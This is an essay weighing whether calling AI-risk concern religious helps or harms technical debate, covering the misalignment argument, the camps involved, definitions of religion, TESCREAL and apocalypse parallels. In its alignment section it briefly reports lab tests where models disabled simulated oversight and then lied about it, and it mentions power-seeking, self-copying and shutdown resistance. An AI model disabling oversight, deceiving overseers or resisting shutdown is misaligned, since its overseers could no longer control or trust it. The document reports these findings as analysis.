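# Does Religious Framing Help or Harm Technical Discussion of AI Risk?

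## The claim that AI could end humanity, and the three ways it is called religious

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of the people who take it seriously helped to create the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Other researchers consider the chance negligible. The two sides argue partly about machines and partly about each other, and their arguments about each other often use religious language. Opponents call the worry a faith or a cult. Some enthusiasts and some worriers describe AI in terms of salvation and doom. Churches have also joined the discussion themselves. The term "religious framing" covers all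 three.

### The argument in five steps

AI could lead to extinction by two routes, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, sort the literature. People could misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by getting its help with a deadly pathogen. Or AI systems could pursue goals that clash with human interests. The fear of clashing goals is the more prominent, and the reasoning behind it fits into five steps:

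1. AI systems will become much more capable, perhaps reaching superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every mental task.
2. Companies will build systems that act on their own and carry out long plans without a person approving each move.
3. Nobody yet knows how to set the aims of such systems reliably.
4. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any aim, so a system with the wrong aims would have reason to seek them.
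5. A capable enough system could then slip out of human control, and people might never regain it.

Capability is the easiest part to measure. METR, an independent research firm, estimated in early November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as they had a year earlier. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) attributes the change to AI's growing usefulness in improving Anthropic's own models. This makes I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a system that can improve its own intelligence could use each gain to make the next, more relevant. Swoboda and colleagues include such an explosion in their reconstruction of the argument, but the argument doesn't need one. In its place, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known six-premise version requires only that powerful systems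 become feasible by 2070 and that people have strong incentives to build them.

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require. They failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed agents with "high levels of cyber autonomy" among its updates, so the February judgment is better treated as out of date.

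The third step concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce. Sometimes the training target is a poor stand-in for the real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong thing from a good target. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

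Neither example is frightening, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument's real weakness is the gap between a misplaced coin and the end of humanity. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that advanced systems need not misread instructions as crudely as the classic thought experiments suppose. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent does during a task. In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Those tests are limited too, because the oversight was simulated and the instruction pushed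 the models towards ruthlessness.

Thorstad mainly attacks the fourth step, known as instrumental convergence. He thinks its defenders conflate three claims: that power would help most agents reach their goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue power, and that most will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

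The bank example works because Thorstad already has those other values. People dispute at the third step whether training gives an AI system anything equivalent, so his objection to the fourth step is only as strong as his answer on alignment. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that objections like those in an earlier paper of his are mainly negative, meaning that they find the power-seeking claim lacks support but do not offer a comprehensive case against it.

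Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Its likelihood depends on both the systems and where people deploy them. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The argument doesn't require a conscious machine, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that it does as a common misconception. The same paper quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found extreme confidence in either direction hard to justify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found too little evidence to determine whether the capabilities and tendencies of existing systems would develop into a loss of control.

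### The people in the dispute

Alignment researchers, many of them at AI companies, do the technical work on the third step. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI ends normal life for his readers, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. The blogger Wennerberg (2026) cited both estimates in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* and was struck by how casually Hubinger gave his.

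Rationalists are the community that grew around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. They discussed AI risk at length well before the public did. Yudkowsky holds that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger popular with rationalists, is less certain. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports Alexander's estimates of the risk as between one in five and one in three.

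Effective altruists try to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, and their movement is a large funder of AI safety work. Many of them are also rationalists.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Most think the existential risk is low and expect enormous benefits, and some argue that going slowly is the real danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist.

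Another group of critics, prominently the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, puts present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy first. Many of them say that talk of extinction distracts regulators and feeds hype. However, Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further than these critics and describes the extinction story as imposed by the AI industry itself.

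The AI companies are on several sides at once. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a New York Times article in which Jasmine Sun says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes both that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market flotation in November 2026. By the end of that month, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

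These groups overlap. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn that it is a caricature to divide people into one camp concerned with present harms and another concerned with future catastrophe. Members of each camp disagree among themselves, and many people belong to neither. Pinker, a psychologist who has doubted the extinction scenarios in print since 2018, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes going to parties where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct.

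### Three kinds of religious framing

In one kind of religious framing, people describe a group they don't belong to. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* He meant people like Yudkowsky, who had condemned the attack. By contrast, Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses "AI cult" for the billionaires and companies racing to build superintelligence. She describes the beings they expect as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, which is much more than the five steps require. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of futurist ideologies that includes both sides. So a listener can't tell from the word "cult" alone which view of AI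 the speaker rejects. Bristow and colleagues report that some alignment researchers also complain that critics use words such as "pseudo-religious" instead of making an argument.

Religious framing can also be a pattern in how people inside the debate think or talk. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel has imagined a future in which humans "merge with technology" and so fulfil "most of the promises of religions". His case is clear because he draws the comparison himself, but often an interpreter has to supply it. Torres sees the Rapture in the "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, and the last judgement in visions of AI catastrophe. People who use those ideas may not see any such parallel, in which case the pattern is an interpretation open to dispute.

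The remaining kind is a deliberate appeal to religious values or institutions. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, joined Microsoft and IBM in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles for the technology. The Academy took a moral position openly as a religious institution, so readers can accept or reject that position without looking for a hidden theology or deciding whether engineers belong to a cult.

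### What makes a discussion technical

A discussion is technical when its claims specify a kind of system, a mechanism, and an observation that would count for or against them. For example, someone might claim that agents trained with rewards for finishing tasks, regardless of how they finish them, will act outside their permissions in more than 5% of runs. The system is an agent trained this way, and the mechanism is that the training rewards forbidden shortcuts as well as permitted ones. The observation would come from running the agents a thousand times, and the claim would be wrong if they acted outside their permissions in only 12 runs.

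An engineer cannot test the claim that "the machine god is coming" because it does not specify which machine, how it will arrive, or a date by which the speaker would have to admit being wrong.

Tone is a poor guide to whether a claim can be checked. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 because humans are in its way. The passage is lurid, and Pinker quotes it with disbelief, but it gives a weapon, a motive and a date, so readers can check it once that date has passed. "Advanced AI raises profound questions for society" is inoffensive, but it predicts nothing that anyone could check.

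Bare probabilities fall somewhere in between. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade has an outcome and a deadline but no mechanism, and humanity's survival over those ten years would do little to disprove it. This is why much of the technical work looks at earlier and smaller events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking precursor capabilities, such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, and how often systems actually use them. A high rate of shutdown resistance would make one step of the argument harder to dismiss, though it would not prove that extinction is coming. A rate near zero across many realistic tests would make that step easier to dismiss.

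### A group's character and its claim's truth

Whether the people who fear AI behave like a religion and whether AI could escape human control are separate questions that need different evidence. To learn about the group, an investigator would look at how members treat doubters, who controls their money and housing, and what happens to those who leave. To assess the claim, the investigator would look at training methods, test results and the permissions that companies give their AI agents. The answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, because a cult could be right about a danger that level-headed engineers had misjudged.

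People in the dispute do separate the question of whether the movement is religious from the question of whether AI is dangerous. Some participants in the rationalists' own forums mock the movement as a cult but still insist that the danger needs an answer on its merits. Wennerberg calls the forecasters prophets of doom and explicitly declines to evaluate whether their predictions are true. Torres regards the TESCREAL bundle as a secular religion. According to Religion News Service, Torres also believes that any attempt to build the utopia it promises will end in human extinction.

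The questions matter when outsiders have to take someone's word. A legislator cannot rerun a laboratory's experiments, and so has good reason to care whether the witnesses come from a group that punishes doubt. That affects how far to trust their testimony, though the experiments would have the same results whoever ran them.

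## Definitions of religion, and the parallels with apocalyptic belief

Whether concern about AI is a religion depends on how religion is defined, and scholars of religion have never agreed on a definition. Paul Griffiths wrote in 2000 that their discussions of the concept make the confusion at the Tower of Babel seem minor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*. Most definitions are based on what people believe in, what the belief does for them, or how many typical features of a religion a group has.

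### Three ways to define a religion

In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion by its content, as "belief in spiritual beings". He wanted a minimal definition that required Europeans to put the Navajo and the ancient Athenians in the same category as themselves. However, most people today consider Buddhism a religion, and some forms of it have no gods. A century later, another anthropologist, Clifford Geertz, also defined religion by its content, but more broadly, in terms of a "general order of existence", meaning a culture's picture of the overall shape of reality. His definition includes belief in karma and the Dao, which have no minds. For Geertz, a ritual that doesn't refer to such an order is secular, however strongly people feel about it.

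Content definitions also need to exclude things that are invisible but ordinary, such as nations and economies. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack proposed in 2013 that religions concern the "superempirical": realities that nobody can observe and that nothing observable has produced. An economy doesn't qualify, because people produce it by working and trading. A superintelligence wouldn't qualify either, because engineers would build it out of computer chips. But in *Mathematics and the definitions of religion*, Schilbrack (2017) accepts that his earlier definition was flawed because, as critics had pointed out, it made the study of mathematics a religion.

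A functional definition identifies religion by what a belief does for people rather than by what they believe in. The sociologist Émile Durkheim (1912) defined a religion as a system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich (1957) defined it as whatever concern dominates a person's life and organises their values. Marxism, nationalism and capitalism can all qualify, and scholars have argued that they do. Other writers have added white supremacy, anti-racism and celebrity fandom. Yet these definitions exclude some dealings with spirits. If a Thai villager wears an amulet against the spirits in the forest, Durkheim would class this as magic and Tillich would class it as an everyday concern.

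The third approach comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that the things we call games have no single feature in common. They overlap, like the faces in a family. William Alston applied the idea to religion in 1967 with a list of nine features: belief in supernatural beings, a line between sacred and profane objects, rituals, a moral code, religious feelings, prayer, a world view, a life organised around that view, and a group that all of this binds together. A group with enough of them is a religion, though Alston never said how many are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler version, with five features and a threshold of three:

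- belief in superempirical beings or powers
- ethical norms
- worship rituals
- benefits that participants expect from taking part
- a sense of being a distinct community

A group with all five features is a typical religion, and one with three is a borderline case. A group with two is at most a "quasi-religion", which is not a religion but may be well worth comparing with one.

### Four cases

The table applies the three approaches to four cases. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, above all ageing and death. Way of the Future is a church registered with the US tax authorities by Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars.

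| Case | Content | Function | Family resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% | No | Only if the worry organises their life | No: two features at most |
| A transhumanist who expects technology to make them immortal | No | Probably | Borderline: norms, benefits, community |
| A climate scientist | No | Only if the work organises their life | No: two features at most |
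| Way of the Future | Doubtful, because people would build its god | Unclear | Borderline or better: worship, benefits, community |

The AI researcher and the climate scientist are classified the same way under every approach. Both study a physical danger. An AI more capable than any person would be superhuman only in the sense that a chess program already is, which isn't what Tylor meant by a spirit. Each has at most two features of religion, professional norms and a feeling of belonging, and nurses and accountants have these too.

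Under a functional definition, the 10% estimate doesn't affect whether AI risk counts as someone's religion. Of two researchers who hold that estimate, one might test AI agents during the week and sing in a choir on Sundays, while the other has moved in with colleagues, gives away half their income to prevent extinction and has lost interest in everything else. Only the second has made AI risk a religion in Tillich's sense, though the first may have one through the choir. So a critic who relies on Tillich to call AI safety a religion has shown only how much some people care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that if people define religion by its function and then find it in every culture, its universality is "not a discovery but a product of one's definition".

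The transhumanist is harder to place, because they have exactly three of the five features: ethical norms, expected benefits and a distinct community. Schilbrack would settle such cases with what he calls an "anchored" definition, which requires belief in something superempirical. The transhumanist's three features don't include that belief, so under the anchored definition transhumanism isn't a religion.

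The anchored definition excludes Way of the Future, the only group in the table that set out to worship anything. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, by Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, reports that Levandowski told the tax authorities the group's focus would include "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In a 2017 interview, Levandowski asked what people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, if not a god. But he also said that it wouldn't be the kind of god that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. It would be a god "not found, but made", to borrow a phrase from The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026), and a manufactured god fails the superempirical test. The exclusion looks like a fault in the definition, or at least a sign that nobody wrote it with AI in mind.

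It is also unclear whether the church ever united anyone, as Durkheim's definition requires. Levandowski closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, about $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced a revival and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Epstein tried to reach him for comment several times between 2018 and 2021 but never got a response.

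In 1902 the psychologist William James described religion as the belief that there is an unseen order and that our highest good lies in adjusting ourselves to it. People who fear AI believe almost the opposite, since they think events are heading somewhere terrible and want to stop them. Accelerationists who hold that the universe tends towards ever greater intelligence, and that people should help it along, fit the definition better. This doesn't prove much, because James's wording is vague enough to include political and economic orders too, but it is a reason not to assume that the pessimists are the more religious side.

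A stipulated definition of religion can't be wrong, but it can be unhelpful. A tax office deciding whether a group is a religion needs a yes or no answer, and a definition with a single required feature provides that. A list of features is more useful for comparing the groups in the AI dispute, because it shows which features each group has and which it lacks.

### Prophecy, tribulation and an all-powerful mind

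A group that meets no definition of religion can still tell a story that resembles a religious one. Most comparisons with religion concern apocalyptic belief, the expectation that the present order will soon end in judgement, destruction or salvation.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known comparison in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both titled *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the ancient texts, God overthrows the oppressors, makes a perfect new world and raises the righteous in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect what Geraci calls a "fantastic paradise" (quoted in Thelot 2026, *The AI Apocalypse*). In their version, minds leave their failing bodies for machines, and technological progress takes God's role. The parallel is close, but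 both writers are optimists, so it applies more to people who look forward to superintelligence than to people who think it could kill them.

Thelot extends the comparison to the pessimists with a six-stage template: the world is spoiled, a prophet warns of a cataclysm, a period of tribulation follows, humanity's survival is at stake, a higher power intervenes, and a utopia begins. In Thelot's AI version, the spoiled state is our flawed bodies, which AI is supposed to free us from. Job losses and upheaval are the tribulation, and misaligned superintelligence is the threat to survival. The researcher who solves alignment is the saviour, and the utopia is one of abundance and digital life.

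Thelot builds this story from the views of people who disagree with one another. The hope of escaping the body comes from transhumanists, while the fear of extinction comes largely from people who want AI companies to slow down or stop. Someone can think AI might kill everyone without thinking that the human body is a fallen state. The secular version of the template is also loose. Thelot's example of rescue by a higher power is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, so an astronomer's warning about a real asteroid would fit much of the template.

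Epstein also draws a parallel with hell. A LessWrong member called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible. It could do more good the sooner it existed, so to make people hurry, it would torture everyone who had heard about it and not done their utmost to help build it. This idea became known as Roko's Basilisk. Some forum members compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven or hell is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky eventually banned discussion of the topic and said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

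The evidence doesn't support Epstein's description of the basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future. The ban shows that a moderator thought the post harmful and that some readers were badly frightened, but a thought experiment can frighten people who don't belong to any belief community. Epstein himself allows that many people who play with such scenarios may not be serious. Lincoln Cannon, a leading theologian of Mormon transhumanism, gave him a firmer example, telling him that the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological singularity are "the same thing" in Cannon's mind. Cannon draws that parallel himself, though he speaks for Mormon transhumanists and hardly for the whole industry.

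In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Moynihan finds older parallels for both accelerationists and those who urge caution about AI. He traces the belief that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is imminent or inevitable, and that nothing recognisably human may survive it. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, thought that technological civilisation was building a planetary brain, and that completing it would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan sees little new in accelerationists who would welcome this outcome. He compares them with the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who believed that what is godly is beyond moral restraint and tried to become godly by giving up morality. Those who urge caution have a forerunner in Gregory of Nyssa, who warned in the fourth century against "arriving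 too quickly at the limit of perfection".

Moynihan compares superintelligence itself to the God of late medieval theology. Some Islamic and Christian thinkers, including William of Ockham, objected to the idea that God had to make the world according to reasons people could understand. They stressed that God was free to have done anything, and ended up with a mind of unlimited power whose actions no one could predict. To make this less alarming, theologians distinguished God's "ordered" power, or what God actually does, from God's "absolute" power, or everything God could do. Moynihan compares the two to aligned and unaligned superintelligence. Some assumptions in technical work on AI mirror this theology, but he still calls the risks "very real". He also relates the parallels to an older argument between Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg over whether modern ideas of progress are religion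 in disguise.

### Religious language among AI builders

People who build and fund AI also use some of this vocabulary. In a 2013 blog post, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that the most successful founders set out to create something closer to a religion than a company, and that forming a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. He was writing about start-ups in general, and he used "religion" in the functional sense defined above, to mean zeal and a sense of mission rather than belief in a god.

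Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, examines later examples in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). Andreessen's 2023 manifesto reads like a creed, with sentence after sentence beginning "We believe", and "We believe in evolution" appears twice. Altman has announced an "intelligence age" that will follow the agrarian and industrial ages, with wonders that soon become routine. Even Amodei, usually the least exuberant of the three, describes the peace and prosperity that AI could bring as where "humanity was already headed", and says that AI only gets us there sooner.

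The creed-like style isn't strong evidence of anything, since a manifesto is supposed to state beliefs. The idea that history has a destination matters more. Van Geuns observes that each man places humanity at the threshold of a new stage and treats everything earlier generations wrote and built as preparation for it. That is closer to a claim about the order of the world than a boast about a product is. But Amodei doesn't seem to think the destination is guaranteed, since he expects democracy and the rule of law to win out "if not inevitably, then at least statistically", and he also thinks that powerful AI might destroy humanity.

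*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) calls the industry's spokesmen "a new breed of prophets". The description fits the tone of these texts well, but unlike biblical prophets, who speak for a god, Altman and Amodei speak for commercial companies.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres have turned observations like these into a theory of why the AI race is happening. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The extropians were a 1990s community that discussed AI, uploading minds to computers and settling other planets. Cosmism is nearly the same as extropianism. Singularitarians think that superhuman intelligence is coming and that people should help it arrive. Longtermists consider our effect on the far future a key moral priority. The theory includes claims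 about these movements' history, goals, influence and religious character, and the evidence for each is different.

In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can.

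Van Geuns doesn't deny the historical links but objects to what Gebru and Torres infer from them. Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and statistics developed alongside it, so its connections are too widespread to discredit one group of descendants. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL framework is "highly polemical" and ignores the parts of AI's history that don't fit. He added that few scholars engage seriously with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the term is still fairly new and increasingly used. They said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a movement this dangerous gives people good reason to be upset.

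Torres's reply covers the tone of the work and how many people use it, but not Lazar's point about missing history. That point has some merit, because I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, a generation before the extropians met.

Torres says that effective altruists and accelerationists both want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies. They differ on timing, because many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* concedes some of this. It says that Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, but both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and equal laws would be obvious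 to a medieval peasant. The acronym TESCREAL could similarly help an outsider to Silicon Valley see the assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share.

Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared premises as a single creed. An effective altruist can accept the argument about AI risk and reject transhumanism. Globaia, which has published a summary of the original paper, describes the paper's claim more narrowly, as being about the ideologies behind the race to AGI and not about what every adherent believes. Brennan's objection does not defeat that narrower claim, but it is much stronger against Torres's statement that the two camps have an identical ultimate goal. Brennan says that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal.

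Torres and Brennan also disagree about what it means for humanity to survive. Torres thinks even the best outcome of the AGI race amounts to extinction. Brennan finds it absurd to call Yudkowsky pro-extinction when he is one of the most anti-death people Brennan has ever met. Their disagreement depends on whether a digital copy with someone's memories, personality and preferences would still be that person, which neither historical research nor engineering will settle. If it would, people would live on as uploaded minds; otherwise, they would die and machines would replace them.

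The influence claim has the most direct evidence. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got "many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic with early money from backers connected to the movement. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, though probably because he enjoyed the insult.

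These facts show that the ideas reached the founders. Torres goes further, claiming that the race emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission" of realising utopia. Supporting that claim would require showing that the companies would have acted differently without these ideologies, which is difficult because ordinary commercial motives could also explain what they did. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, tries to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, but it opens with a complaint about the trillions of dollars that Altman wants for it. That much money attracts people who have no interest in cosmism. Brennan notes that many people working in AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

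Torres lists the bundle's religious promises: immortality, the end of suffering, a paradise in the literal heavens, and even resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen soon enough. Torres has also described the movement as the work of atheists whose lives lacked the meaning religion used to provide. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan is "all for religion".

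Brennan is in effect rejecting a functional definition of religion, with the familiar objection that it counts too many things as religions. That counts against the part of Torres's case about meaning and purpose. It doesn't affect the list of promises, which is a claim about what people believe. That claim holds up well for transhumanists, but less well for someone who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets.

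Van Geuns would keep the phrase "secular religion" but stop using it as an accusation. Torres uses it to expose a fake, but Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", said openly that a science should take over religion's work of guiding statecraft and sex. He wrote in 1904 that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Van Geuns thinks the phrase is more useful for identifying places where people expect a better age to begin.

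### Apocalypse and extinction

Torres sees a parallel between forecasts of AI catastrophe and the last judgement. Moynihan has long distinguished apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes a moral order, because the wicked get what they deserve and suffering turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction ends moral order, since the physical universe carries on with no one left to make moral judgements. He writes that "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction heralds only the ending of sense". In a 2020 book, he argued that this difference makes the idea of human extinction distinctly modern.

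Several of the parallels look weaker given this distinction. In Thelot's template, tribulation is a filter that only the worthy survive. The five-step argument for AI risk has no such filter. A misaligned system that killed people because they were in its way would kill safety researchers as well as investors, and the deaths would redeem nothing. The argument resembles prophecy only in being a warning. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen, and would be glad to lower that figure.

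Taking the moral order out of the story weakens the parallel between God and an all-powerful AI much less, because Ockham's God already had power that people could not predict or hold to their own idea of goodness. The two still differ in degree. An AI would have to be more capable than its human opponents to escape their control, which is far less than omnipotence.

Whether the parallel extends to the final state depends on what a person hopes for. The five steps end with people losing control and don't include a paradise, so someone can accept all of them and want only for ordinary history to continue. But many people in the dispute also expect that an aligned superintelligence would end ageing and scarcity, or fill the galaxy with happy minds. They see few outcomes between damnation and salvation, which does resemble Christian belief. Moynihan sees the idea that aligned AI would settle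 humanity's questions for good as a form of the old hope for a millennium, a thousand years of happiness after history ends. He would rather people worked on making the world "survivable rather than solved".

The distinction also classifies some beliefs in unexpected ways. Roko's Basilisk is a true apocalypse, since it judges people and punishes them for what they failed to do. So is the optimistic kind of accelerationism in which humanity gives way to something better. An early accelerationist website announced that "we have no affinity for biological humans", and promised to preserve "the light of technocapital". Humans might vanish in that story, but for a purpose. A forecast that a badly trained system will kill everyone by accident has less in common with the Book of Revelation.

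Moynihan cautions that his distinction separates two ideas more cleanly than it separates the people who hold them. Someone can have a sound reason to worry about extinction and still stretch it to satisfy a wish for cosmic meaning that their culture inherited from religion. He now suspects he did this himself at the end of his 2020 book, when he wrote about the possible final triumph of intellect over nature.

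## Whether a religious origin or resemblance counts against the claim

Critics who notice religious patterns in the fear of AI often conclude that the fear is mistaken. Some argue that nobody should trust it because it descends from Christian ideas about the end of the world. Others argue that it is probably wrong because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. A belief can fail one of these tests and pass the other. For example, the fear that overpopulation would cause mass starvation across the world was based on population statistics rather than scripture, but it still didn't happen.

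### The genetic argument

A genetic argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of where it came from. Against the fear of AI, it needs three premises:

1. Christianity taught people to expect that history would end in catastrophe and salvation.
2. The belief that AI could end humanity descends from that expectation.
3. A belief with that kind of ancestry is unjustified.

The best-known argument of this type concerns the modern idea of progress rather than AI risk. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith, following the jurist Carl Schmitt, argued that this idea is secularised eschatology, meaning Christian teaching about the end of the world with God removed. In his view, Christians had expected history to move towards redemption, and modern people replaced redemption with a better society. According to Moynihan, Löwith thought this made the idea of progress illegitimate,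 because the modern age claimed to have broken with religious dogma and to rely on reason alone. Readers after the Second World War were receptive because godless philosophies seemed to have repeated the persecutions of the religions they replaced.

Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had not been taken from Christianity. In his account, Christians had expected the world to end, and throughout the Middle Ages it did not. People slowly began to think of history as something they made themselves, through discoveries and inventions that built on one another, and the idea of progress grew out of that experience. But Christianity had also accustomed people to asking what history as a whole is for. When its answer lost authority, people kept asking the question and used the idea of progress to answer it. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning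 that a new idea takes over a position an old one has left empty.

On this account, it is reasonable to say that medicine has improved and will probably keep improving. Someone who says that all of history is heading towards perfection has stretched the same idea to answer a question it can't answer. Blumenberg blamed this mostly on Christianity, which had created a demand for complete answers and then failed to satisfy it.

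If belief in AI risk turned out to have a religious ancestor, Löwith would think this discredited the belief, while Blumenberg would see a reason to separate the part that people have evidence for from whatever they added to meet an old need.

Löwith's version also counts against the people most likely to use it now. An accelerationist who dismisses AI safety as Christianity in disguise depends on the idea of progress, which Löwith was attacking. If religious ancestry makes a belief unjustified, it does so for optimists and pessimists alike. Moynihan adds that people who expose "secular religions" often assume their own view has no theological residue, and he doubts that anyone's view is free of it.

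### Whether the belief descends from Christianity

It is hard to establish that an idea has a religious origin. Moynihan traces the link between perfection and destruction to what may have been an accident of language. The Greek word for perfection, *teleios*, is related to words for "end" and "die", and Sanskrit and Arabic terms for spiritual perfection also suggest extinction. Neoplatonist philosophers turned the association into a doctrine that a mind can be perfected only by losing everything that makes it an individual. Christian theologians then applied that doctrine to the whole history of the world.

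This is a plausible history of an idea, but it doesn't show that a computer scientist's forecast comes from that idea. The resemblance could be inherited, or theologians and engineers could have separately had the same simple thought, that something far more powerful than us might not spare us. The Sanskrit and Arabic words suggest that the thought was never exclusively Christian. To show descent, a historian would need evidence that the people who developed the argument about AI took the expectation from Christianity and wouldn't have reached it otherwise.

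The timing of modern fears partly tests whether a Christian upbringing is enough to make people expect a technological apocalypse. If it were, the expectation should have spread as soon as industry began to change daily life in Christian countries. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* looks for it around the 1770s and again from the 1860s, and finds almost nothing. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end, but the public paid little attention. The fear became popular only after the First World War, in which trucks carried huge numbers of men to the front and machine guns killed them.

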